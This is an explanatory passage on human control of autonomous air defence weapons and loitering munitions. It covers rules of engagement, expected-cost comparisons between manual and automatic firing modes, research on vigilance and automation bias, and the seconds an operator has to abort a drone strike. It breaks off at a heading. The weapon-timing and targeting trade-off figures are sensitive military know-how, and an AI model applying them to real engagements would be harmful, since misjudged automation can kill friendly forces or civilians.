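In the example of the six missiles, the operator has no time to consider a separate "engage hold" for each track. An order that stops all firing is more practical in a large raid, but it leaves the ship undefended, so the operator will probably hesitate to give it without good evidence that something is wrong.

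A commander also has to check that the person at the console is able to use these orders. Hawley complains that officials claimed "positive human control" over a system even when this meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, a weapon with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its controls allow. A munition built without a communications link gives the operator no way to use such orders, so the limits on its targets, area and duration have to be tighter.

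The last criterion is authority. Higher headquarters usually knows more about friendly flights, but asking it takes time. The U.S. Army normally leaves the authority to identify objects with the highest level that can manage the engagement, but it wants to delegate authority to fire "to the lowest level possible". For weapons that shoot at rockets and small drones, it delegates the decision because there isn't time to wait for an answer from higher headquarters.

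Commanders can give a battery too much freedom to fire or too little. The battery that shot down the Tornado acted on its own under the self-defence rule, with almost no contact with headquarters. According to Hawley, after the F/A-18 shootdown the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. He says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask, so this decision effectively "took Patriot out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, so the restriction was never tested.

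### Turning the criteria into orders

A crew under attack can't work through seven criteria. Commanders settle most of them beforehand and pass the results down as rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fight and within what limits. The U.S. Army divides its air defence rules into six categories:

- the right of self-defence
- identification criteria
- fire control orders, such as "hold fire"
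- weapon control status
- levels of control, which fix who may authorise an engagement
- modes of control, which fix how closely higher headquarters directs the unit

The area air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, declares a weapon control status for a particular area and time. A status can apply to one kind of weapon, one block of airspace or one type of aircraft. The first two columns of the table follow the Army's definitions, and the third shows what each status implies for an autonomous mode.

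| Status | What the crew may fire at | Implication for an autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Targets in self-defence, or on orders from the proper higher authority | The mode stays off unless self-defence or a specific order covers its use |
| Weapons tight (the normal status) | Targets identified as hostile under the rules | The system may attack what meets the criteria for "hostile", so everything depends on those criteria |
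| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder may become a permitted target |

The weapons control status determines what the unit may attack, and the mode determines whether a person or the weapon starts the attack. The two are set separately, so changing the status between "weapons tight" and "weapons free" doesn't switch a weapon into or out of automatic mode.

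"Weapons tight" requires someone to identify an aircraft as hostile before it is fired on, so how well it protects friendly aircraft depends on the criteria for hostility. The U.S. Army's examples include appearing to be in an attack posture and failing to give a friendly identification code. If the rules treat a missing code as enough, a broken transponder can get a friendly aircraft shot down under "tight" as well as under "free". A person can consider the context when judging "attack posture", but software needs measurable values such as speed, height and heading, and a friendly aircraft descending towards its base may match them.

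Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, self-defence is inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, but it may or may not extend to defending others. Special instructions normally specify whether it does. For an autonomous mode, someone has to put that decision into the weapon's settings before an attack. Otherwise, a battery under "weapons hold" might automatically defend a neighbouring unit when its orders allow it to defend only itself.

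The Army's manual takes its definitions of the three statuses from a joint publication. The US military later reissued that publication in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, so the current wording may differ in detail.

For example, an order might permit the autonomous mode against ballistic missiles, in one sector, under "weapons tight", for as long as the air defence warning is red. In US usage, red means that an attack is imminent or in progress, and yellow means that one is probable. When the warning drops to yellow, the crew returns to manual mode. This order limits the targets, the area and the duration, and makes it clear when the crew must switch back.

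Orders permitting the autonomous mode should also cover loss of contact. Army doctrine uses "autonomous operations" to mean that a unit has lost all communication with higher headquarters, and the British board used "autonomous" in the same sense after the Tornado shootdown. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for firing, under the last orders received. If those orders permitted the autonomous mode, the commander needs to know whether the permission still applies when nobody can warn the unit about friendly aircraft.

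### Weighing missiles stopped against wrong attacks

The criteria can conflict, as when a raid is too large for people to handle but the sky is full of friendly aircraft. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, a paper in NASA's archive, offers a way to choose between a person and a machine for detecting failures by comparing the expected value of using each. This depends on how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how likely a failure is, and how much good or harm right and wrong decisions would do.

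The same reasoning works for the choice between manual and autonomous modes. Let $n_h$ be the number of hostile objects and $n_f$ the number of friendly or civilian ones. Let $m$ be the chance that a given threat gets through, and $f$ the chance that the weapon wrongly attacks a given friendly object. $C_h$ is the cost of a threat getting through, and $C_f$ is the cost of a wrong attack. The subscripts $M$ and $A$ stand for the manual and automatic modes. The expected cost of staying in manual is:

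$$n_h m_M C_h + n_f f_M C_f$$

The expected cost in automatic is the same expression with $m_A$ and $f_A$. Automatic is better when its cost is lower, which rearranges to:

$$n_h(m_M - m_A)C_h > n_f(f_A - f_M)C_f$$

The left side is the harm the autonomous mode prevents by stopping more threats, and the right side is the harm it adds by attacking more friendly objects.

Suppose ten hostile missiles are coming. Each has a 0.4 chance of getting through in manual mode and a 0.1 chance in automatic mode. The chance of wrongly attacking a given friendly object is 0.0001 in manual mode and 0.002 in automatic mode. For simplicity, count a missile that gets through and a wrong attack as equally bad.

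| | 1,000 friendly objects | 10,000 friendly objects |
|---|---|---|
| Extra missiles stopped in automatic | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 |
| Extra wrong attacks in automatic | 1,000 × 0.0019 = 1.9 | 10,000 × 0.0019 = 19 |
| Better mode if the costs are equal | Automatic | Manual |

The two columns differ only in the number of friendly objects. If a missile getting through would do as much harm as a wrong attack, automatic mode is better when there are fewer than about 1,580 friendly objects. With 10,000, it is still better if a missile getting through would do more than 6.3 times as much harm as a wrong attack. That might be true of a chemical warhead falling on a crowded base when the wrong attack would hit a two-seat jet. It's much less likely if the wrong attack would hit an airliner.

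The rule does not account for the cost of changing modes. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), which concerns robots in general, compares the expected future cost of human and autonomous control and includes the cost of handing over. A person in control keeps it unless the advantage of handing over is large enough to justify the switch. For a weapon crew, a small advantage might not be worth the confusion of a change in the middle of a fight. If the number of friendly aircraft keeps moving between 1,500 and 1,650, the crew should choose a mode and stay in it.

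Automation can also be partial. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) models it as a matter of degree. In the model, the best level of automation falls when failures are more likely, when the resulting harm is more severe, or when extra automation makes a failure more likely to cause harm. A commander could apply this rule separately to each type of target or each sector, and might choose automatic mode against ballistic missiles and manual mode against aircraft.

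### Can a commander use such a rule?

One objection is that nobody knows these quantities in combat. A commander can't know how many missiles the enemy will fire. The error rates come from tests, and Hawley reports that when a test departed from its script, Patriot operators still had the same kind of trouble as in 2003. The enemy can also change the rates by using decoys or flying in unexpected ways. Errors may also come in clusters, since one wrong setting could put every aircraft on a route at risk, and an average rate doesn't show this.

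The rule is also open to a moral objection, because it measures harm to aircrew, people under a missile's path and airline passengers on a single scale. Many people would say that lives don't belong on such a scale, and that a commander has no right to trade one group's safety for another's at a fixed rate.

The rule can be useful without exact values, because staff can try a range of figures during planning and see whether the answer changes. With ten missiles and only 100 friendly objects, the autonomous mode stops three more missiles but makes 0.19 more wrong attacks. If a wrong attack and a missed missile count as equally bad, the mode would still be the better choice with an error rate 15 times higher. With about 1,600 friendly objects, small changes in the guesses reverse the result, so the rule can't settle the matter, which is also useful to know. A commander who decides without the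 rule still has to guess at the same quantities, and nobody else can examine those guesses.

The moral objection is harder to answer, but the rule can still help commanders without requiring them to put a value on lives. They can list missiles stopped and wrong attacks separately. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* defines an "efficient frontier" of policies for which no alternative lowers either cost or expected loss without raising the other. By the same logic, a commander can reject any setting that both lets more missiles through and causes more wrong attacks than another. Someone must still choose among the remaining settings, where, for example, stopping three more missiles might mean 1.9 more wrong attacks.

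In the ResQu model, the values in such a calculation can come from the operators, the system's designers or the organisation that deploys it, and the choice matters. A crew in the path of a missile has reason to give $C_h$ more weight than a pilot overhead would. That is an argument for settling the weights before the attack, at a headquarters responsible for both the base and the aircraft. The law also rules out some options whatever the total, and the duty to verify targets still applies when the total favours automatic mode.

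The rule also has the weakness that it only ranks the two modes, and both may be unacceptable. Suppose the manual crew simply accepts the computer's labels, so that its chance of a wrong attack on each friendly object rises from 0.0001 to 0.0018. With 10,000 friendly objects, the manual crew would make 18 wrong attacks and the automatic mode 20. Automatic mode would still stop three more missiles for only two more wrong attacks, so under the rule the commander would switch it on. The commander should instead fix the identification problem or order the battery to hold fire, rather than choose between the modes.

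## How operators notice that the situation has changed

Once an autonomous mode is on, the operator's job becomes supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automatic system, watching it and intervening when needed. The commander chose the mode for a particular situation, such as a missile raid in airspace with few friendly aircraft, and someone has to notice when that situation changes. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, describe a "Catch-22" in which designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then rely on a person to decide when the machine is wrong.

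### What the operator has to watch

An operator has to follow the outside situation, the weapon's state and the communications link. A display can show some changes in each, but others leave no sign.

| What can change | Signs a display can show | Changes that leave no sign |
|---|---|---|
| Outside situation | A new track, a track that turns or slows, an IFF reply | Refugees start using a road that no sensor covers, or the enemy begins flying drones along an airliner's usual route |
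| Weapon's own state | The current mode, or a fault that the built-in tests can detect | Interference creates a false track, or the weapon meets objects unlike those in its tests |
| Communications link | A warning that the link is down, or the time of the last message | The link works, but nobody has passed on the news |

The changes in the last column are harder to deal with because a display can show only what the system was designed to measure. In 2003, however closely the Patriot crews in Kuwait watched their screens, they could not have learned from them about the false tracks seen in Jordan.

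Silence on the link may mean that nothing has happened, that headquarters is too busy to call, or that the link has failed without a warning. Scheduled calls remove some of this ambiguity. If headquarters is due to call every ten minutes and doesn't, the crew knows that something is wrong with the link or at the other end.

A crew can lose track of the weapon's mode, even though a display can easily show it. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. Operators with poor awareness of the mode might turn off or ignore alerts. An operator might also change a setting and then fail to return to the correct mode. Some soldiers dismissed the problem because their training covered it, but others thought it could lead to damage to the system or the shooting of friendly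 forces.

### Perceiving, understanding and foreseeing

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, gave the standard account of situation awareness in 1995. In her account, situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

At the first level, for example, an operator sees a fast track descending towards the battery. At the second, the operator realises that the track is on a return route to a friendly air base, at a time when a flight is due. At the third, the operator foresees that the track will soon meet the weapon's criteria for an incoming missile if the pilot keeps descending. The third level is the most useful in an autonomous mode, because an operator who waits for the weapon to classify the aircraft as hostile may be too late to stop the weapon.

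A brighter symbol or a louder alarm mainly helps with the first level, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 went wrong at the second.

The soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed also saw an incomplete understanding of how the system works as the most serious problem. They ranked eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission, with 8 as the worst score, and gave this one an average of 6.9. Trouble combining critical information into an accurate picture came second, at 5.6, and automation bias came second to last, at 3.0. Most soldiers said the Army had stressed the dangers of automation bias so heavily that they wouldn't simply accept the system's recommendations.

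That ranking is based on opinions, and people who trust a system too much are unlikely to notice that they do. The specialist warrant officers in the sample, who knew the system especially well, worried more about automation bias than the others did, although the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. The soldiers also disagreed about whether an evaluator can observe situation awareness directly. Some said that a lack of it became clear only in the review after an exercise, so a crew may lose it without anyone noticing at the time.

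Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects awareness in a 1995 experiment on route planning. Participants chose routes with different amounts of help from an expert system, from none to a system that made the choice itself. The researchers then made the expert system fail. Right after the failure, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had been choosing routes themselves. They had perceived the basic facts about as well but understood them less well. Intermediate levels of automation reduced awareness less than full automation did. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving an answer.

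In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found a similar trade-off. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. A weapon in autonomous mode goes further, because it also carries out the action it chooses.

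### Deciding whether a change is real

Operators see many small irregularities on their screens, most of them meaningless, so an operator who notices one still has to decide whether it justifies stopping the weapon. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s partly to analyse the work of radar operators, separates two factors in this decision: how well the operator can tell a real change from noise, and how much evidence the operator wants before acting.

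Suppose that at each check the operator forms an impression of how strongly the evidence points to a real change. When nothing has changed, the impressions vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When something has changed, they vary around a higher value, $d'$, with the same spread. The operator intervenes whenever the impression exceeds a criterion, $c$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

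$$\text{share of real changes caught} = 1 - \Phi(c - d')$$

$$\text{share of false alarms} = 1 - \Phi(c)$$

A false alarm here means the operator stops the weapon for no good reason. With a separation of 2 standard deviations and a criterion at 1, the operator catches 84 percent of real changes and has a false alarm in 16 percent of checks where nothing has changed. With the criterion at 2, those figures fall to 50 percent and 2 percent.

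Pressure not to interrupt the weapon makes operators wait for stronger evidence before they conclude that the situation has changed. An operator who stops a battery during a raid may let a missile through, and a commander may have reprimanded the last person who stopped one unnecessarily. As a result, operators miss half the real changes instead of a sixth, even though they see the screen as well as before.

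Rare changes push the criterion in the same direction. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 checks, and something has really changed in ten of them:

| Criterion | Real changes caught | Real changes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 157 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 23 |
| 3.3 | 1 | 9 | 0.5 |

The total number of mistakes is a poor way to judge a supervisor, because it counts a needless pause the same as failing to notice an airliner. An operator trying to minimize the total would choose the last row, with fewer than ten mistakes, but someone who never looked at the screen would make only ten.

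The best criterion depends on how often changes occur and on what each kind of mistake costs. If $p$ is the chance that something has really changed, $C_s$ the cost of stopping the weapon needlessly and $C_m$ the cost of missing a real change, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is:

$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_s}{C_m}\right)$$

If the situation has changed in one check out of 100, and missing a change is as bad as stopping needlessly, this gives the criterion of 3.3 in the table. The criterion returns to 1 only if missing a change is 99 times as bad. A commander who wants an operator to intervene on modest evidence has to say so clearly beforehand and accept the needless stops that follow.

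A better display or an independent source of information can increase the separation, which pressure can't do. With a separation of 3 and the criterion at 2, the operator catches 84 percent of real changes with 2 percent false alarms. These numbers are illustrative, and a real operator watches a track develop over time instead of making isolated checks. But they show why an order to be more careful is a poor substitute for better evidence. If the order only lowers the criterion, the crew will catch more real changes but will also stop the weapon more often when nothing has changed.

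### Long watches

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which participants watched a single pointer move around a plain clock face, one step every second. The pointer jumped two steps twelve times in each half hour of a two-hour watch, and participants had to press a key each time.

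The young servicemen in Mackworth's experiment missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour, about 26 percent in the second, and only slightly more after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement, and later experiments found it in people supervising semi-automated trains, industrial processes and computer networks.

People may miss more signals as a watch goes on partly because they learn how rare the signals are and demand more evidence before responding. But in 1979 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman showed that people can also get worse at distinguishing signals when events come quickly and they must compare each one with something in memory. The crew of the Vincennes had that kind of task when they compared altitude readings in their heads.

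Patriot operators on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time, according to Drzymala and colleagues, while most of the fall in detection in Mackworth's test came within the first hour. The comparison is loose, since a Patriot crew doesn't stare at a single pointer and has other work to do, which brings its own difficulty.

### Watching a system that usually works

Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America ran the best-known experiments on how people monitor automation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. The participants knew that the computer would miss some and that they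 had to catch those themselves. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on.

For half of the participants, the computer caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5 percent or 56.25 percent. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The groups began at similar levels in catching the faults the computer missed, but from the second block onwards the participants with changing reliability did significantly better. After the fourth block they were catching more than 80 percent of these faults, while the others stayed at a low level.

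Whether the constant reliability was high or low made no significant difference. People who saw the computer miss seven faults in every block still monitored it poorly, so frequent failures alone didn't keep them alert. The researchers thought constant reliability led people to settle early on a view of how the automation worked and stop questioning it. When the computer stopped catching faults for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up.

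*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with a total of 40 participants. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting failures when the computer's reliability was constant than when it varied. But when participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

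The competing tasks therefore seem to have mattered as much as trust. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the field and also concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In a later experiment with twelve people, moving the gauges to the centre of the screen didn't solve the problem. Patriot crews face a similar difficulty when one operator manages the system's settings while also controlling its fire, which they call "double-hatting". The soldiers in the 2019 interviews tended to regard it as inevitable.

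A supervisor with no other tasks can still perform poorly. Mackworth's participants had a single task and got worse at it during a two-hour watch, compared with 30-minute sessions in Parasuraman's laboratory. Mackworth's signals came every two and a half minutes on average. Young and Stanton suggest in *Attention and automation* that attentional capacity shrinks as mental workload falls, which could explain why people perform poorly when they have too little to do. If they are right, an operator who has been idle for hours will face a sudden raid with less capacity than usual. Too much competing work and too little work can therefore both hurt performance, and the experiments don't show how much is safe for a weapon crew.

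Another experiment in the 1992 report examined how often people notice when automation performs slightly badly. Participants supervised an automated task while performing two others, and the researchers introduced small deviations, such as a slow drift of the target. Afterwards, participants reported noticing 50 percent of the deviations in tracking, 40 percent in gauge monitoring and 25 percent in fuel management, the most complicated task.

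### Relying on the computer's answer

Automation bias means following an automatic system's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied both in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they had 80 student volunteers use a basic flight simulator in two groups. One group had only its instruments. The other also had a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right.

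The students without the computer responded correctly to about 97 percent of the events that the computer failed to announce, compared with about 59 percent for the students who had it. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the instruments, the students followed it about 65 percent of the time. They had all the information they needed to avoid both errors.

A commission error can happen because the person does not look at the other evidence, looks and decides to discount it, or looks straight at it without taking it in. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline-type pilots in simulated flights and found that, when the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never been there. An operator who sincerely reports having cross-checked a target may therefore be wrong, which matters for inquiries as well as for monitoring.

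Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question with a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

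People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving advice from an AI. The rate was 25 percent among people with moderate knowledge and experience, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little familiarity makes people overconfident in AI. The results give this some support, but a changed answer isn't necessarily an error, because some participants changed from wrong to right. People who rarely changed their answers may have been using good judgement or being stubborn.

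For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9 percent. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the estimates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

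The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source of the advice was described as extensively tested, while the young members of the public responded almost equally to both descriptions. This is some evidence of calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable a system is in the case at hand. But the advice was right or wrong at random however its source was described, so the cadets were responding to the description and not to the quality of the advice.

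The experiment can't separate the effect of military training, which Kahn and colleagues cautiously credit, from other differences between the cadets and the public. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 percent, barely better than guessing. People who can do the task have better grounds for rejecting bad advice. A gap remains after the statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores, but the analysis can't adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which AI tools became far more familiar, or for whatever leads people to choose West Point.

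The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their aversion to algorithms. The paper defines following advice as switching to it. The 516 cadet trials it analyses are close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). If those trials include rounds in which the AI's advice matched a cadet's correct first answer, cadets who sensibly kept that answer were counted as rejecting the advice.

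Rejecting correct information can also be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues give the Vincennes as an example, but their claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner goes further than the Fogarty report's finding about the system's altitude data.

### From the laboratory to a weapon crew

Most of these participants were students or ordinary members of the public, and none of their mistakes could get anyone killed. The West Point study is valuable because experiments on automation bias with military participants are scarce, but answering a 12-minute survey for course credit is very different from operating a weapon nine hours into a shift. The survey also measured only commission errors. It had no condition in which the AI failed to report something important, as happens when a weapon attacks a wrongly classified target without warning the operator.

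Participants in the survey judged each aircraft before they saw the advice, whereas in Patriot the computer classifies the track first, and the operator sees the symbol before being able to form an independent opinion. That probably makes the survey an easier test than the real task.

Failures in laboratory experiments are also far too frequent to represent real operations. In Parasuraman's experiments, the computer missed a fault at least once every five minutes. A weapon's operator who worked 12 hours a day and met one serious misclassification a month would watch for 360 hours per misclassification, more than 4,000 times as long. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered images, like those from a baggage scanner, miss more targets when targets are rare. Observers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when one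 image in 100 did. If the trend continues at still lower rates, laboratory results overestimate how reliably operators will notice a weapon's errors.

Professional skill may counteract this effect. In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues had described, using licensed operators in realistic nuclear control-room simulations, and didn't find it. Experts with a deep understanding of the plant apparently coped with failures even under heavy automation. This is a good reason not to apply results from students directly to crews, although nuclear operators usually have more time than air defence operators and don't face an adversary trying to deceive their sensors.

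Experience doesn't fully protect against automation bias, however. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from about 82 percent to 45 percent among the most experienced. This suggests that automation bias affects professionals doing their own job, not only students.

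The laboratory experiments are therefore good evidence of the kinds of error to expect, but not of their frequency. A commander can reasonably assume that some operators will overlook a silent failure or accept a wrong label, but cannot use the percentages from these experiments to predict how often a particular crew will do so.

### What helps people monitor

Alerts draw attention to changes that a tired or busy operator might overlook. Parasuraman and Riley list the conspicuousness of a system's indicators among the factors that affect monitoring. The value of alerts depends on their accuracy. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that a diagnostic aid less than about 70 percent reliable left people worse off than having no aid.

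A good alert creates a different problem, because people begin to treat its silence as evidence that all is well. The students in the 1999 flight simulation did this, and so missed about two in five of the events that the alerts didn't announce. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to calling all such behaviour "over-reliance", because the errors have several causes, and training or new procedures don't address all of them. An operator who searches first where the alerts point may be using limited time sensibly. The designer can help by showing which failures the alerts can't detect, so that the operator doesn't take silence as a sign that those failures are absent.

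Confidence displays show the system's estimate of how likely its classification is to be correct. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested one in 2006 with pilots who used an automated aid to deal with ice on a simulated aircraft. Some pilots saw only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group were more likely to reverse a decision when the aid was wrong, and had fewer stalls.

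In a weapon, the confidence estimate usually comes from the same sensors and software as the classification, so interference that produces a convincing false missile track might also produce a high confidence score. A display that showed which independent sources had confirmed the track would be more informative.

A forced check requires the operator to do something before accepting the system's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had some people make their own decision before seeing an AI recommendation, and made others wait or ask for it. These methods reduced overreliance on wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did. Participants rated the designs that reduced overreliance most the worst, which suggests crews might look for ways around such a check. In a 2025 review summarised by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti also favour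 designs that make people verify an output independently. They warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

Requiring operators to check every track brings back the shortage of time that justified autonomous mode. It might be more practical to require the check only for tracks with unusual features, or for objects near a known friendly route. The weapon would wait for approval in those cases and keep firing automatically in the others. This works only if the software can recognise the unusual cases, and it might well have classified the false missile tracks of 2003 as ordinary.

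Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a separate experiment that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong directives. If two operators each missed 40 percent of silent failures and their errors were independent, both would miss only 16 percent. Two people looking at the same display under the same assumptions evidently don't make independent errors. A second operator is likely to help more if they have a different source of information, such as the flight schedule or a radio link to the air base.

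Holding people accountable for their monitoring has also produced mixed results. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. That association came from an analysis after the experiment, so it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Careful pilots may also tend to feel more responsible.

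The oldest evidence is for rotating operators. When Mackworth let participants alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their detection stayed near its initial level. Changing the task can also help. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy gave participants manual control of an automated task for ten minutes and found that they monitored it better afterwards. A weapon crew can't safely take manual control in the middle of a saturation raid, but it could work through simulated tracks in quiet periods.

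Half-hour rotation needs at least two qualified people for each console, but a Patriot control van has a crew of three, one of whom handles communications. Each change also brings in someone who hasn't seen the last half hour. The newcomer may know that a track is heading south but not that it came from a friendly base. With two operators at the consoles, staggering the changes would keep one person on duty who remembers where the track came from.

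## Taking control back, and weapons that cannot be recalled

An operator who notices a change still has to stop the weapon. They can do so only if the controls allow it, the communications link works and enough seconds remain.

### When to stop, and how

Six kinds of event can justify disengagement:

- An unexpected object enters the area, such as an ambulance on a road that the commander believed was empty.
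- An identification becomes doubtful, for example because a supposed missile is flying at the speed of an aircraft.
- A sensor fails or contradicts another sensor.
- The link to the weapon or to headquarters goes down.
- The time limit expires.
- The mission has already succeeded.

Software can detect an expired time limit and usually a lost link, but the other triggers tend to need a person. Operators can easily miss that a mission has already succeeded, because nothing looks wrong. If one drone has destroyed a fuel truck, a second drone heading for the same spot may arrive while medics are treating the driver, and its operator will know the truck has been hit only if someone reports it.

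The ways of stopping a weapon differ in what they leave running.

| Means | What it stops | What may go on |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | New shots and, where technically possible, missiles in flight | The autonomous mode itself, which may resume firing when the order ends |
| Change of mode | Further attacks without approval | Missiles already in the air, and a queue of tracks that people must now handle |
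| Abort | One attack | An armed weapon that may look for another target |
| Recall | The whole mission | An armed aircraft flying back over friendly troops |
| Self-destruction | The weapon | Falling debris, and any other munitions launched with it |

When the crew doubts an identification, usually only one track is affected, so they can stop that attack and keep defending against the rest. A faulty radar puts every track in doubt, which is a reason to leave autonomous mode altogether. After an abort, the operator has to check what the weapon will do next. A loitering munition that breaks off one dive but stays in autonomous mode might select another target close to the people the operator wanted to protect.

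### The time budget

Suppose a munition sends pictures to an operator who checks the display every 30 seconds. A change can happen at any moment between two checks, so on average 15 seconds pass before the operator sees it. The operator needs 10 seconds to understand it and 5 to decide and act, and the command takes 1 second to travel over the link:

$$15 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 31 \text{ seconds}$$

If the final dive lasts 12 seconds and the change happens as the dive begins, the operator can't stop the attack. Watching the display constantly wouldn't help, because the other steps still take 16 seconds.

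Twelve seconds is a realistic figure for a dive. The Hornet, a fixed-wing loitering munition that Ukraine uses in large numbers, typically flies at 300 to 500 metres and dives at 200 to 300 kilometres per hour, according to Euromaidan Press. A dive at a steady speed and a 45-degree angle would take between 5 and 13 seconds. The operator has less time than that to call it off, because the aircraft needs height to pull out.

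When the change happens earlier, success depends partly on luck. The wait for the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 seconds. If $W$ is the number of seconds between the change and the impact, the chance of stopping the attack in time is:

$$\frac{W - 16}{30} \quad \text{for } W \text{ between 16 and 46}$$

| Seconds between change and impact | Chance of stopping the attack |
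|---|---|
| 12 | 0 |
| 20 | 13 percent |
| 31 | 50 percent |
| 40 | 80 percent |
| 46 or more | 100 percent |

Because the average is 31 seconds, an operator who has exactly that long fails half the time. A commander who wants a dependable veto has to plan for the worst case, 46 seconds.

Deciding beforehand when to abort saves the most time. If the operator has a standing rule to abort whenever a person appears near the target, understanding the situation might take 3 seconds and acting 2. The link delay brings the total to 6 seconds, which fits inside a 12-second dive if the operator is already watching. But the rule leads to more needless aborts, because the operator no longer checks who the person is.

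Giving one operator more weapons to supervise leaves less time to intervene with each. An opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post argues that a soldier who approves strikes by five drones is in control, but that with 50 the role is "more symbolic than real". If the operator looks at each drone in turn for 5 seconds, each one is seen every 25 seconds when there are five drones and every 250 seconds when there are 50. With 50 drones, a change goes unseen for more than two minutes on average.

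### What happens when people take over

The assumed 10 seconds for understanding is hard to check against weapon crews, but there is a good deal of research on drivers taking over from automated cars. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before an obstacle. With less warning, drivers acted sooner but less well, braking more and checking their mirrors less. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let 26 drivers take over at their own pace when nothing was wrong, and the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. An average can hide a slow minority, which is a problem for a plan that relies on a single figure.

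A person who takes back the controls can also need time to regain full control. In a 2014 study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds after the handover to steer steadily again.

Sending an abort command is easier than taking over a car, because it is a single action. Running the air defence by hand afterwards is closer to what Merat's drivers had to do. Drivers in these experiments had the advantage of a signal telling them when to take over, whereas a weapon operator often has to discover the problem alone.

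### Mode confusion

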